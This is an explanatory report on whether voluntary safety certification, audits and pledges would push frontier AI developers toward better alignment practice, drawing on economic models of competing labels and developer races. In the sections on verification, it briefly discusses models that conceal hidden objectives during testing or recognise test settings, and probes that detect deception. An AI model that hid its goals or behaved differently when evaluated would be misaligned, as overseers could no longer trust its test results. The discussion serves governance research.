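# Whether voluntary beyond-compliance safety certification pushes AI developers toward stronger alignment practices

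## What beyond-compliance safety certification is and how it could change AI development

In beyond-compliance safety certification, a company voluntarily has someone check whether its safety practices exceed what the law requires, and receives a certificate if they do. Companies have long sought similar certificates for quality control, environmental management and green buildings. In AI, most of the interest is in certifying frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. The legal requirements they would have to exceed are recent and fairly limited. California's SB 53, whose implementation Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine in *Trust but Verify*, relies mostly on disclosure and incident reporting.

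Supporters hope that a certificate will give developers a commercial reason to do more alignment work, which involves making models pursue the goals their developers intend and checking whether they do. Nobody yet issues a mature certificate for this work on the most advanced models, which means much of the evidence has to be indirect.

### Certificates, audits, pledges and scorecards

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet specified standards. The label is the visible mark the body issues. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses a wider definition that includes self-certification, where the applicant issues its own certificate. It distinguishes between the certifier, who grants the certificate,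 the assessor, who does the examining, and the audience, whom the result is meant to inform.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. Certification of a management system shows that a developer has procedures for handling AI risks, but it doesn't show how any particular model behaves.

An audit is an examination that may lead to a certificate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe two auditing activities: verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by outside auditors with deep access to non-public information.

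A pledge is a public promise. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A safety framework is more detailed. It is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A scorecard is a set of grades that an outside group gives companies, usually without asking them. For example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on an earlier set of pledges.

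Two questions separate these instruments: who sets the standard, and who checks.

| Instrument | Who sets the standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A standards body, certifier or government | Usually an outside assessor, at the company's request |
| Audit | A law, an industry standard or the company's own policy | An outside auditor with non-public access |
| Pledge | The company, often in talks with a government | Often nobody |
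| Safety framework | The company | The company, sometimes with invited outsiders |
| Scorecard | The grading group | The grading group, mostly from public information |

The boundaries are loose in practice. The White House accord is a pledge that includes outside assessment, which seems to move it towards certification. But as Desai argued in *Schellman CEO* (2026), it doesn't specify who may do the assessing or what counts as independent, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. (Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and has an interest in strict rules about who may perform them, but the gap does exist.) Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some US proposals would instead have government license private verifiers,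 called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify developers against stated safety outcomes.

### Which safety work counts as alignment

"Safety" at a frontier developer covers several kinds of work, and a certificate could reward one without improving the others. Alignment practices include testing whether a model deceives its operators and having a rule that delays release if the model fails that test. Security protects the company's assets, for instance by guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft or limiting which employees can access them. Misuse safeguards address harmful use of the model, for instance by blocking requests for help with weapons or closing accounts that hackers use. Transparency includes publishing test results and reporting serious incidents to a regulator.

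Brundage and colleagues similarly list misuse, unintended behaviour and information security as separate categories of risk for an auditor to cover. Alignment falls mainly under unintended behaviour, which they describe as including harm from a system "pursuing the wrong goal".

Transparency causes most of the confusion because outsiders can observe it easily, which tempts graders to grade it. A developer that starts publishing its deception tests has become more transparent, but it may be training its models exactly as before. Disclosure could still lead to better alignment later if customers or regulators read the results and react, though showing that this happened would require separate evidence.

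### Why good alignment work goes unrewarded

Outsiders can learn some qualities of a product by observing it many times, such as whether a system treats groups of users fairly. Cihon and colleagues contrast these with "Potemkin attributes", which nobody can identify without inside information, such as how extensively a developer tested a system before release. Most alignment practices are Potemkin attributes. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that developers often keep their alignment methods, training data and model internals private, which makes it very hard to know what they did. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to assess, because regulators cannot independently determine which ones exist or what they can do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

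Publishing test results helps less than one might expect. Brundage and colleagues note that readers rarely learn the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They add that some details should stay confidential anyway. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a company documenting its system's flaws reveals them to plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that publishes little avoids that risk.

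This creates what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Suppose two developers sell similar models and one spends an extra $50 million a year on alignment. If customers cannot tell which one did, they will pay the same price for both, leaving the more careful developer $50 million a year worse off.

This is probably too bleak as a general description. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. In this market, competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's safety investment. That reasoning works for failures that customers notice and lose money on. It applies much less to a hidden tendency that appears rarely, or only in later and more capable systems.

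### The chain from certificate to changed practice

A certificate can improve alignment only if its standard tracks alignment, and such a standard is harder to write than one for, say, data security. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's outputs can show that a capability is present but cannot show that a hidden objective is absent. A model that conceals such an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. This is a practical concern because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

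Examining a model's internal computations may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple classifiers applied to those computations caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But this method requires access to model internals, which independent verifiers ordinarily lack. If certification relies on output tests alone, a developer could therefore meet every requirement and be certified with a misaligned model. Cihon and colleagues call this kind of failure "means-ends decoupling", in which a company satisfies criteria that do not serve the certification's purpose.

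Certification next needs an honest check that the company meets the criteria. Without one, a company can hold the certificate without meeting them, a failure called "symbol-substance decoupling". Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by qualified outsiders who gather their own evidence. AI is still some way from that. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* describes safety claims as still resting entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues record. Still, developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that need private information. Even a well-regarded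 outsider may need the company's help. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR used model credits paid for by OpenAI when it investigated a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Someone then has to notice the certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who argue for a new certificate, compared ten existing AI governance instruments and rated six as sending no market signal. They gave their top rating for market signal only to the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer scheme.

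Noticing has to turn into a reward, and the reward has to exceed the cost. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists easier entry to foreign markets, less duplicated compliance work and lower liability risk among the possible gains. The size of the reward is only part of the calculation, though. Let *R* be the value of holding the certificate, *c* the cost of the better practice, *p*₁ the chance of passing with that practice and *p*₀ the chance of passing without it. If the assessment fee is the same either way, a profit-seeking applicant adopts the practice for the certificate's sake only when

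$$R\,(p_1 - p_0) > c$$

If a certificate is worth $30 million and a safety practice costs $10 million, whether the practice is worth adopting depends on how much it improves a developer's chance of passing. If careful developers, who adopt it, pass 90 per cent of the time and careless ones pass 70 per cent, the practice adds $6 million to the expected reward, which is less than it costs. If a stricter check lets careless developers pass only 20 per cent of the time, the practice adds $21 million and is worth adopting. With a lax check, a large reward mostly leads developers to apply without adopting the practice.

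Finally, the developer has to do something it would not otherwise have done. Even a compulsory rule may fail to achieve this if it is too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* reports that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

### Four possible results and how to recognise them

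If certificates arrive and developers want them, events could go several ways, and more than one of these could happen at once.

In the hopeful case, companies compete on safety by improving their practices to match or beat a rival's standing. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to encourage this by making differences in quality visible. Evidence of such competition would be one developer certifying to a demanding standard and a competitor responding with a substantial change, not just an announcement. For example, the competitor might start testing for deception before its own staff use a model.

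Label inflation, in which more companies hold certificates or higher grades without changing their practices, can produce the same announcements as real competition, so counting certificates can't distinguish the two. That requires a measure of practice that the certifier doesn't produce, such as how often outside researchers find serious failures in certified models that the developer's own tests missed. If grades rise while that rate stays flat, the label is inflating.

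In a split market, some developers certify to a strict standard while others take a weak certificate or none. The sign of a split market is that the same few companies stay at the top year after year while the rest do not improve. Brundage and colleagues worry about this outcome because responsible developers would bear the costs of auditing while the public remained exposed to the industry's weakest members. Improvement at the top may not do much to reduce a risk that one careless developer could impose on everybody.

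Voluntary practice can also become a binding floor, the minimum that law requires of every covered developer. The evidence would be a statute or regulation that adopts an earlier voluntary practice and applies it to companies that had declined it. The law may require less than reformers wanted. Seth and Sankarapu observe that SB 53 left out the third-party safety determinations in SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also fear that companies do no more than the legal minimum. They describe a similar process driven by customers rather than legislation. Business customers began to demand SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how service companies protect data, until vendors could hardly do without it, though a vendor willing to lose those customers could still refuse.

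### Why certified companies may look better anyway

Suppose four of ten developers already run thorough deception tests, and only those four apply for a certificate, and all pass. The certified companies would all run the tests and the others would not, but the certificate would not have changed any company's practices. This is the selection effect, where certified companies look better because the companies that applied already had better practices.

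The same doubt applies to research on older certificates. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certification was correlated with environmental management practices, and those practices with better environmental performance. They take these findings as a sign that well-designed programmes can change what companies do, but the correlations alone cannot establish that. They also report that firms with higher revenues tend to adopt certification more fully because they can afford to, and such firms might well have had better practices without any certificate.

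Comparing a company with its own past helps control for wealth and culture, which may not change much in a year, but not for other events during that time. A developer that obtained a certificate in 2026 and added new alignment tests might have been responding to SB 53, to the White House accord or to models that had learned to recognise the old tests. It might also have applied for the certificate because it was about to expand its testing and expected to pass.

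A stronger design compares the change at certified companies with the change at similar uncertified ones over the same period. Comparing companies that barely passed with companies that barely failed would be better still. Both comparisons would underestimate the certificate's effect if competition on safety led uncertified companies to improve too. Frontier AI also has very few companies to compare, so dated records of who changed which practice, and why, will have to provide much of the evidence that statistics provide in larger industries.

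### What stands in for a mature certificate

As of late 2026, no mature certificate for frontier alignment exists, although companies can obtain certificates for their AI management procedures or for some AI agents. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit gives. The level is higher when the auditor has more access and takes less on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* also treats the assessment of AI systems as an open problem, partly because it is difficult to build tests that measure what the assessor means to measure.

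The institutions are also unfinished. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan their own standards authority, modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the companies' talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

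Each of the available substitutes lacks something different. Other industries have long-established certificates, but their assessors examine things like waste handling, whereas an AI model could behave differently because it is being inspected. Pledges and safety frameworks come from AI developers and sometimes address alignment directly, but outsiders can seldom confirm that a company has kept to them. Scorecards are produced by outsiders, who must rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

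## Economic models of competing safety labels

Economists have modelled what happens when several organisations offer voluntary labels for the same kind of product. Most of this work is about environmental labels, where the problem is similar to the one in AI safety because buyers would pay for better practice but can't see it. The models predict which way incentives push if certain assumptions hold, but not how big the effect would be for AI developers, and none of them is about alignment. "Quality" in these models means any practice that costs money and that buyers only learn about from a label.

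### Why an industry label is usually weaker

*Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) examines whether adding a second label to a market helps or hurts the environment. It opens with a dispute over timber. Environmental groups launched the Forest Stewardship Council's label in 1993, and a year later the American paper and forest industry's trade association created a rival scheme that gave its members more flexibility.

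In the model, each of many firms chooses a level of improvement *s* in its practices. This costs the firm θ*s*, where θ is its own cost per unit of improvement. Buyers pay a price *p*(*s*) for a product they know to be at level *s*, and each further improvement adds less to the price than the one before. Without a label, buyers can't tell firms apart and pay every firm *p*(0), so no firm improves.

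Now suppose a sponsor offers a label to any firm that reaches a standard *s*. A firm certifies if the price minus its cost is more than it would earn unlabelled, which means

$$\theta < \frac{p(s)-p(0)}{s}$$

Firms below this cutoff improve to exactly *s*, because going further earns them nothing, and the rest do not improve. A stricter standard makes each certified firm improve more but lowers the cutoff, so fewer firms certify.

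A sponsor's best standard depends on its goal. A public-interest sponsor, such as an environmental group, wants the largest total improvement, so it tightens the standard until the loss from firms dropping out cancels the gain from those that stay. An industry sponsor wants the largest total profit, so it tightens the standard until the extra price buyers will pay equals the average certified firm's extra cost. Fischer and Lyon prove that, under a mild condition on how costs vary between firms, the public-interest sponsor sets the stricter standard when each sponsor has the market to itself.

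When a strict label and a weaker industry-sponsored label both exist, firms usually sort themselves by how much it costs them to improve. Firms with the lowest costs choose the strict label, those in the middle choose the weak one, and those with the highest costs choose neither. The industry sponsor then sets an even weaker standard than it would have if its label were the only one, because the firms that could improve most cheaply have chosen the strict label and the rest want an easier standard.

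### A worked example

We calculated the numbers here ourselves using Fischer and Lyon's model. We assume that buyers pay *p*(*s*) = *s* − *s*²/2, which rises until *s* reaches 1, and that firms' unit costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cutoff for a single label is then 1 − *s*/2.

A public-interest sponsor maximises the total improvement, which is the standard times the share of firms that meet it, *s*(1 − *s*/2). It therefore sets *s* = 1, half the firms certify, and the total improvement is 0.50. An industry sponsor on its own sets *s* = 2/3, so two thirds of the firms certify, but the total improvement is 0.44.

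When both sponsors are present, the strict standard stays at 1 and the industry standard drops to 1/2.

| Labels on offer | Standards | Firms that certify | Total improvement | Total industry profit | Firms at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1/2 |
| Industry only | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.148 | None |
| Both | 1 and 1/2 | 1/4 strict, 1/2 weak | 0.50 | 0.156 | 1/4 |

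The total doesn't change because the weak label leads some firms to improve less and an equal number to improve more, by the same amount. A firm with a unit cost of 0.4 certifies and earns 0.10 when only the strict label is available. When the weak label is introduced, the firm can earn 0.175 by switching, so it cuts its improvement from 1 to 1/2. A firm with a unit cost of 0.6 would lose money on the strict label but makes a small profit on the weak one, so it goes from no improvement to 1/2.

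The share of firms that are certified has meanwhile risen from half to three quarters. Counting certificates would show a 50 per cent increase with no extra improvement, which is label inflation even though every certificate is accurate.

The total also doesn't show how many firms improve enough to prevent a particular harm. If preventing the harm takes an improvement of at least 0.8, the share of firms that prevent it falls from a half to a quarter when the industry label arrives. If an improvement of 0.4 is enough, the share rises from a half to three quarters. Whether the industry label is good or bad therefore depends on how much improvement is needed to prevent the harm, which can't be determined from the model.

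### When a rival label lowers the total

The exact tie comes from spreading costs evenly, and Fischer and Lyon prove that it holds for any such spread. In their own numerical case, which uses a different price formula, the strict label loses nearly half of its firms, falling from 15.6 to 8.4 per cent of the market, while the industry label takes 42 per cent.

With an uneven spread, what matters is how many firms slip down to the weak label compared with how many step up to it. Keep the standards from the worked example and suppose that 40 per cent of firms have unit costs between 1/4 and 1/2, while only 10 per cent have costs between 1/2 and 3/4. The firms that slip down then take 0.20 off the total and the firms that step up add just 0.05. (In the full model the sponsors would also adjust their standards to the new spread of costs, which this shortcut ignores.)

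Fischer and Lyon simulated many such cases. In every case, the industry sponsor loosened its standard in response to competition, and industry profits rose. The public-interest sponsor sometimes tightened its standard and sometimes loosened it. Whenever it loosened the standard, the total improvement was lower than with the strict label alone. In one case, where buyers paid generously for small improvements, the strict label's share of firms fell from 80 to 20 per cent even though its sponsor had relaxed the standard to keep firms.

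Competition did help in some simulations, usually when a few firms could improve cheaply and most couldn't. No single standard suits both groups, since most firms can't meet a strict one and a lenient one doesn't get the best firms to do as much as they could. Fischer and Lyon suggest that rival labels may therefore be useful early in an industry's life, when few firms have learned to improve cheaply, and that labels should consolidate later. This is a reason to let several AI certificates coexist for now, if alignment expertise is concentrated in a few companies. But the finding concerns total improvement, so it is weak evidence about harms that only a high standard prevents.

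### The case for easier labels

Some practitioners think this analysis is too critical of competition between labels. Joshua Saunders, of the product-rating company GoodGuide, argued in Trellis' *Are There Too Many Eco-Labels and Green Ratings?* that labels need competitors to keep "raising the bar", although he wanted a handful of credible schemes, not hundreds. Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels* responds to Lyon's rebuttal of an earlier post on label proliferation by the same writer. It gives a hypothetical example in which a demanding label earned by only five companies cuts harm by 80 units per company, for a total of 400, while an easier label earned by 20 companies cuts harm by 40 units per company, for a total of 800.

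The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that a second label is necessary. A sponsor that wanted the largest total would choose the easier standard itself, because 800 is more than 400, as the public-interest sponsor does in Fischer and Lyon's model. The example is better read as a warning to sponsors who care more about strictness than results. Lyon's stronger point is that an easier label can draw away companies that would otherwise have met the demanding standard.

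The Trellis reply also addresses this, arguing that the greenest companies will remain good stewards with or without a label. In the worked example, if every firm that had met the strict standard kept its practices after the weak label arrived, the total would rise from 0.50 to about 0.63. But this defence implies that the strict label's apparent success is a selection effect, since those firms would have behaved the same way without it.

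The reply makes two further arguments that the 2014 model leaves out. First, large purchasers can insist on a label only if enough products carry it, so a lenient label may create demand that a strict one could not. For instance, the US government can require its agencies to buy products certified by Energy Star, an energy-efficiency label, because there are plenty to choose from. Second, a lenient label can raise its standard once companies have joined. There is some support for this in forestry, where Fischer and Lyon's 2016 working paper, *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, cites research suggesting that both timber schemes tightened their standards over time, perhaps because consumers' preferences had changed. The OECD's *Multiplication of Environmental Labelling and Information Schemes (ELIS)* also finds evidence that competition made forestry standards converge, but warns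 that convergence can weaken standards as well as simplify them.

According to MediaPost's *EcoLabels*, Lyon proposes having a few labels whose standards campaigners and industry have agreed on, and educating the public about what they mean.

### Labels with several tiers

A sponsor could try to avoid choosing between strict and lenient standards by offering both, as the LEED label for green buildings does with its Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum levels. But a firm that could reach the top tier may settle for the lower one if it is nearly as profitable. In the 2016 version of the model, which has one group of low-cost firms and one of high-cost firms, the sponsor has to prevent this by making the top tier easier. Each unit of stringency in the bottom tier lowers by one unit the highest standard that the low-cost firms will accept.

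In the published version of *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition*, Fischer and Lyon (2019) find that a sponsor with no rival prefers a single standard when enough firms have low costs and the firms' costs are fairly similar. It prefers tiers when enough firms have high costs and costs vary widely. When a public-interest sponsor and an industry sponsor compete, the only equilibrium has tiered labels, and it protects the environment less than the public-interest sponsor would alone. This result is more definite than that of the 2014 model, in which competition could either increase or reduce environmental protection.

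In the working version, both sponsors end up offering the same two tiers, each set at the level most profitable for one group of firms. If the public-interest sponsor sets a stricter standard, the industry sponsor can offer a weaker one and take its firms. Competition still makes the lower tier stricter than it would be under an industry sponsor alone, which would weaken that tier to protect the premium on the higher one. But the public-interest sponsor loses nearly all its influence over the higher tier.

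Brundage and colleagues' AI assurance levels could work partly like certification tiers, although they grade the audit rather than the developer's practices. A developer that can advertise a low level has less reason to give auditors the access that a high level requires.

Tiers also create cutoffs, which can make similar products look quite different. Ansink and Klapwijk (2026), in *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels*, describe two products with greenness scores of 0.18 and 0.22. If a new tier begins at 0.20, buyers may pay a premium for a trivial improvement. In their choice experiment with bin bags, adding a middle tier made people more likely to choose the top tier. Ansink and Klapwijk didn't test how firms respond, but they note that firms could aim for just above a cutoff without improving much. An AI developer could do the same by tuning its models to the test that separates two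 grades.

### Buyers who don't know what a label means

The models so far assume that buyers know exactly what each label requires. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) drops this assumption. In its model, buyers see a label and have to guess both how good the product is and how hard the label was to get.

Suppose quality and the label's standard are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before seeing a label, buyers expect a quality of 1/2. If they know the standard, a label raises that estimate to 3/4 on average, and the lack of one lowers it to 1/4. If they don't know the standard, a label raises the estimate only to 2/3, because it also lowers their estimate of the standard from 1/2 to 1/3, and the lack of a label lowers expected quality only to 1/3. The gap in expected quality between labelled and unlabelled products, which is what a firm gains from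 certifying, therefore shrinks from 1/2 to 1/3.

When a firm earns a label, buyers may conclude that the label is easy to get. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him. It is worst for firms with bad reputations, which also have the most to prove if they have really improved. If an AI developer known for careless releases gets certified, the certificate's reputation might suffer more than the developer's improves.

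Adding labels makes each one less informative if buyers can't tell which are hard to earn, because a label then proves only that the firm met the easiest standard. In our own calculation, which extends the same example, buyers estimate a labelled product's quality at 0.67 when one label exists, 0.63 when there are two and 0.54 when there are ten. With enough labels, the estimate falls back to 0.50, where it was before any firm paid for certification. Firms with good reputations may still have to buy a label, because buyers would be suspicious of a firm without one.

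The same confusion would stop firms from sorting themselves between the strict and weak labels in Fischer and Lyon's model. If buyers in the worked example couldn't tell the labels apart, they would pay the same for both, and no firm would seek the strict one. Three quarters of the firms would certify to the weak label's standard of 1/2, and total improvement would fall from 0.50 to 0.375 if the sponsors didn't change their standards.

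Harbaugh and colleagues recommend that sponsors make one label "focal", meaning that everyone expects any firm that can earn it to have it. Buyers then learn something from its absence, even if they remain unsure of the exact standard. Publishing a clear ranking of labels also helps. Harbaugh and colleagues think uncertainty about what labels mean is most serious in consumer markets, since a business buying materials has good reason to find out. A bank choosing an AI supplier is more like that business, although the bank may not be able to judge from the standard whether the required deception tests are any good.

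Heyes, Kapur and colleagues (2018), in *But What Does it Mean?*, model consumers who can spend effort learning which of two labels is stricter. In plausible cases, making this easier to learn harms the environment, because the labelled firms set prices differently when buyers are better informed, which changes who buys what. So explaining labels to the public is probably worthwhile but isn't guaranteed to help.

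### Certifiers that want to make money

The sponsors in Fischer and Lyon's model don't charge for certification or try to profit from it, but many real certifiers do. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that can discover a seller's quality and choose how much to tell buyers. In the markets Lizzeri considers, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Buyers learn very little, yet the certifier can capture a large share of the gains from trade.

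A small example, again our own, shows how this can happen. Sellers' products are worth anything from $0 to $100, evenly spread, and the certifier passes almost everyone. If buyers expect every seller who could pass to have the certificate, they treat a product without one as worthless. A certified product sells for the average value, $50, so nearly all sellers will pay almost $50 to be certified. Suppose the certifier instead reports each product's exact value. Sellers of poor products no longer want to pay. The most profitable fee is $25, which only the better half of sellers pay, so the certifier's income falls from about $50 per seller in the market to $12.50.

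Sellers in Lizzeri's model can't change their quality, which is a serious limitation when asking whether certificates improve practice. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* lets sellers choose how much quality to produce. A monopoly certifier still blurs the information it provides, but sellers do produce quality, since an uninformative certificate would give them no reason to. The result also depends on buyers caring only about average quality. Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, show that a certifier can't add to the total gains from trade when buyers are risk-neutral. A hospital or government worried about rare disasters would value precise information more.

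Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This is compatible with Fischer and Lyon's result that competition tends to weaken standards, because Lizzeri's certifiers compete to report information about the same sellers, while Fischer and Lyon's sponsors compete by setting different pass marks, and firms choose the one they like best.

If a government licensed several IVOs and required them all to run the same tests and publish the results, they would compete mostly on the quality of their information. If each could write its own criteria, developers could shop for the easiest. The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic looks more like Fischer and Lyon's industry sponsor than Lizzeri's monopolist, because its founders would profit from selling AI, not from certification fees. Later sections cover the evidence on how certifiers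 behave when their clients pay them.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Fischer and Lyon assume so many firms that no single one affects the market, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one company's decision could determine whether a label succeeds. A few large companies could also shape the standard to suit themselves, which wouldn't always make it weak. In the 2016 version, an industry sponsor sometimes sets a standard that only low-cost firms can meet, because keeping the other firms out raises the price of certified products. Leading AI companies might likewise support expensive requirements that smaller rivals can't afford, whether or not those requirements do much for alignment.

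*Competing eco-labels and product market competition* (Li, 2016) models two firms whose choice of label is part of their rivalry. Fischer and Lyon cite another two-firm model, by Ben Youssef and Abderrazak, in which a second label always helps if buyers know which one is stricter, but reduces environmental protection if they don't. With few companies, label competition can therefore be good or bad, and buyers' understanding of the labels matters more.

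Firms in these models improve only as far as buyers will pay. This assumption works reasonably well for an AI system that gives its own users bad advice, but poorly for a misaligned system that harms everybody, because a customer who pays extra for safety then gets only a tiny share of the benefit. In the worked example, if buyers pay a fifth as much for each level of improvement, the strict label alone attracts one firm in ten instead of one in two. Adding the industry label reduces the strict label's share to one in twenty.

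The total may also be the wrong measure. If one careless developer can cause the harm, the outcome depends on the worst firm, and in every row of the table at least a quarter of the firms do nothing. A lenient rival label helps on this measure because it cuts the uncertified share from a half to a quarter. But neither label reaches the firms with the highest costs, and only a binding minimum standard could. The models above also leave out that a voluntary label may make governments less willing to impose such a standard.

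In the 2014 model, every firm starts with the same practices and would improve nothing without a label. The model therefore excludes selection effects, where the firms that get certified are those that already had better practices. Real AI developers already differ a lot in how much alignment work they do, so the model's totals are likely to overstate how much a label would improve practices.

Fischer and Lyon's model assumes that the label is never wrong. This is probably its least realistic assumption for alignment, because tests of an AI system's outputs can miss a hidden objective. Suppose a firm that does no work still passes the check for the strict label 60 per cent of the time, and buyers haven't noticed. In the worked example, honest certification earns a firm 0.5 − θ, where θ is its unit cost, while applying without doing the work earns 0.3 on average. So only firms with unit costs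 below 0.2 do the work. About 68 per cent of firms end up with the certificate, compared with 50 per cent when the check is perfect, but total improvement falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Once buyers notice, they will pay less for the certificate, which gives even the firms that do the work less reason to earn it.

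## Models of voluntary safety during a race and under the threat of regulation

In the labelling models, safety is an expense. In a race it also takes time, and a developer that stops to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Game theorists have modelled this problem, and economists have modelled the related question of how voluntary safety work affects later laws. Most of these models concern pollution or product quality, and even the one about AI doesn't separate alignment from other safety work.

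### A race between two developers

The following game is our own illustration. Two developers compete for a market worth 10, and safety work costs each developer that does it 1. If both or neither do it, each gets 5 before that cost. If only one does it, that developer falls behind and gets 3 before the cost, while its rival gets 7.

| A developer's payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
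| Developer is safe | 4 | 2 |
| Developer is unsafe | 7 | 5 |

A developer earns 3 more by skipping the safety work, whatever its rival does. A certificate must therefore be worth at least 3 to its holder, to cover the 1 that the work costs and the 2 that the developer loses by falling behind. Customers willing to pay the direct cost of safer models might still offer far too little.

If the check is lax, the certificate must be worth even more. If careful developers always pass but careless ones pass 60 per cent of the time, the certificate must be worth 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5, which is more than a careless developer can earn from the market.

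Developers may not want a certificate that works, either. Suppose it is worth slightly more than 3, but only because it takes customers from an uncertified rival. Both developers then do the work and get certified, their advantages cancel out, and each earns 4 instead of 5. They would be better off with a certificate that both could get without doing the work.

This changes if carelessness is also dangerous for the developer. Suppose an unsafe developer has a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Two unsafe developers now expect 3.5 each, so both would prefer that both be safe and earn 4 each. But a developer that is unsafe while its rival is safe still expects 4.9. A joint promise to be safe could solve the problem if the penalty for breaking it were at least 0.9. But if outsiders catch only one breach in ten, the penalty has to be at least 9, nearly twice what a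 developer expects to earn by cheating.

### Pledges with penalties for breaking them

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study voluntary safety promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more. Pairs of developers race over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. They share a small income each round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*ᵣ.

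In the main example, the race lasts about 100 rounds, safety costs 1 per round and the prize is 10,000. Staying safe throughout directly costs about 1 per cent of the prize, and nearly all of the total cost comes from losing the race.

Two safe developers do better as a pair than two unsafe ones when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

but imitation leads the population to safety only when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

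If unsafe developers are 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe developers keep winning and others copy them. Below 33 per cent, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues regard punishing them for it as over-regulation.

Developers can also make a commitment before the race, which binds them only if both agree. Some sign and cheat, while others keep their word, and some of those also punish partners that cheat. Developers that refuse to sign may work safely or race unsafely, and nobody punishes them either way. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the punisher, unless an outside institution imposes the punishment.

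Han and colleagues compare this with punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had promised to avoid it. When punishment is severe and barely slows the punisher, punishing everyone suppresses risk-taking even where developers as a group would benefit from it. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the punished developer, unsafe work remains common in much of the middle range. Commitments give better results in both cases. At a disaster risk of 60 per cent, they reduce unsafe work for most combinations of severity and slowdown to the punisher. At 75 and 90 per cent, both systems lead mostly to safe development, so the voluntary system has little advantage at these highest risks. Institutional punishment gives a similar pattern, although halving its severity weakens the results in the middle range.

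Commitments work in the middle range largely because signers that punish cheats also race unsafely against anyone that refuses to sign, so refusing brings no speed advantage. A certificate holder, by contrast, has to keep up its standards even when its rivals are uncertified, which leaves it with a payoff of 2 plus the value of the certificate in the two-developer game. Han and colleagues found similar levels of safety in a variant where some signers stay safe against everyone, but the signers that punish cheats still drop their precautions against non-signers. The model is therefore better evidence for reciprocal agreements among developers than for a certificate that one developer can earn alone.

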